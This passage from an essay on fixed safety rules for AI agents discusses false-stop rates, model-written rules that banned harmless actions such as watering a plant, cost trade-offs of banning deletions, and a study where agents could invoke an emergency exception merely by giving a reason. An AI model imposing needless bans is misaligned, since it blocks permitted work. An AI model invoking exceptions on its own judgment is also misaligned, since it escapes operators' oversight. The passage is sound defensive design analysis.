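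These results probably overstate how well the rules work, because the researchers wrote the rules after reading descriptions of the dangers in the tests. For the risky programs, the rules also required a person to decide, and that person was one of the researchers, who examined each program carefully, whereas ordinary users approve most of what they see.

The household test also measured false stops. The agent completed 58.6% of the safe tasks without the rules and 54.3% with them. That drop is reasonable for a rule that prevents a fire, though large for one that only saves tokens.

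### When a fixed rule is wrong

A rigid rule can do harm in an unforeseen situation. When Wang and colleagues had a language model write the rules, it turned a vague warning about spilling liquids into a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. It also wrote a rule that a car should brake suddenly whenever an obstacle was within five metres, which in traffic could cause the kind of accident the rule was meant to prevent.

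A ban can be worth having even if it is usually wrong. Suppose an agent tries to delete a table. Blocking a deletion the company needs costs $50 in delay, and allowing a mistaken one costs $100,000. By the formula in the first section, the ban is worthwhile if more than about one deletion in 2,000 would be a mistake.

That calculation fails if the delay is dangerous. If an agent finds customers' card numbers in a public folder, a ban on deleting files would leave the numbers exposed until someone answered. The operator can avoid this by allowing a milder action that is easy to reverse, such as closing public access to the folder. An agent that reaches a limit needs a safe action it is allowed to take, just as a diver at the turn point can always swim out.

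An emergency exception is one alternative, but Lee's results suggest that an agent shouldn't decide when to use it. The tools in that test accepted the emergency option as long as the agent gave a reason. If the exception is for incidents, the tool should check that somebody has declared one. If software can't check whether the exception applies, a person should decide whether to allow it.

Operators should also record every false stop and adjust the rule between runs. Changing a limit during a run is riskier, because the person who wants the result has a reason to keep raising it. Four $50 increases would raise the migration's budget from $250 to $450 without anyone deciding that the job was worth $450. Someone who isn't waiting for the new database should approve any increase, based on a new estimate of the total remaining cost.
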